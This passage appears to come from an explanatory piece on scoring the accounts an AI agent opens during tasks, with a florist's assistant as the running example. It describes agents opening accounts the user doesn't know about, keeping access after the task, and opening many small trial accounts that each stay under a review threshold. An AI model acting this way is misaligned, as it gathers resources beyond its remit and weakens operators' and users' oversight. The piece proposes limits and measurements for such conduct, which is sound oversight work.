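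The second developer account gets the highest score even though it's free. The florist doesn't know about it, can't easily close it, and might lose her original account if the map company objects to duplicates. The phone number scores a point on the last question because cancelling it wouldn't close the accounts the assistant already opened with it.

If the main worry is money, the cloud account is more dangerous than the developer account, as many people would expect. The score measures how much an agent gains and keeps, so it's a poor guide to how large a bill could get. A spending cap limits the bill more directly.

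How an operator sets up an account can matter as much as the kind of account. Suppose the florist's software keeps the key to the cloud account and gives the assistant a token that works only on one machine and expires when the task ends. The assistant then has no lasting access, and other agents can't use the token, so the score falls from 6 to 2. The florist would still have to approve the contract and the price, because a low score doesn't mean she has agreed to them.

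Adding up the scores has a weakness, as the case of the four free workers shows. An agent could open ten trial accounts that score 4 each without having to ask the user, even though together they might provide more computing power than one account that scores 6. An operator would therefore also need a limit on the accounts as a group, such as requiring the agent to ask the user after the third new account in a week. To apply that limit, the operator has to recognise accounts under different names as belonging to the same agent, which is much easier from the operator's own records than from a service's.

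The same scores could help researchers measure what models are inclined to do. They could give several models the same ordinary tasks, none of which mention accounts, and add up the scores of the accounts each model still controls at the end. A model that opened an account for a task and then closed it would score lower than one that kept it. Models that can't register would also score low, so the researchers would have to compare only models that can complete the sign-up forms when asked.
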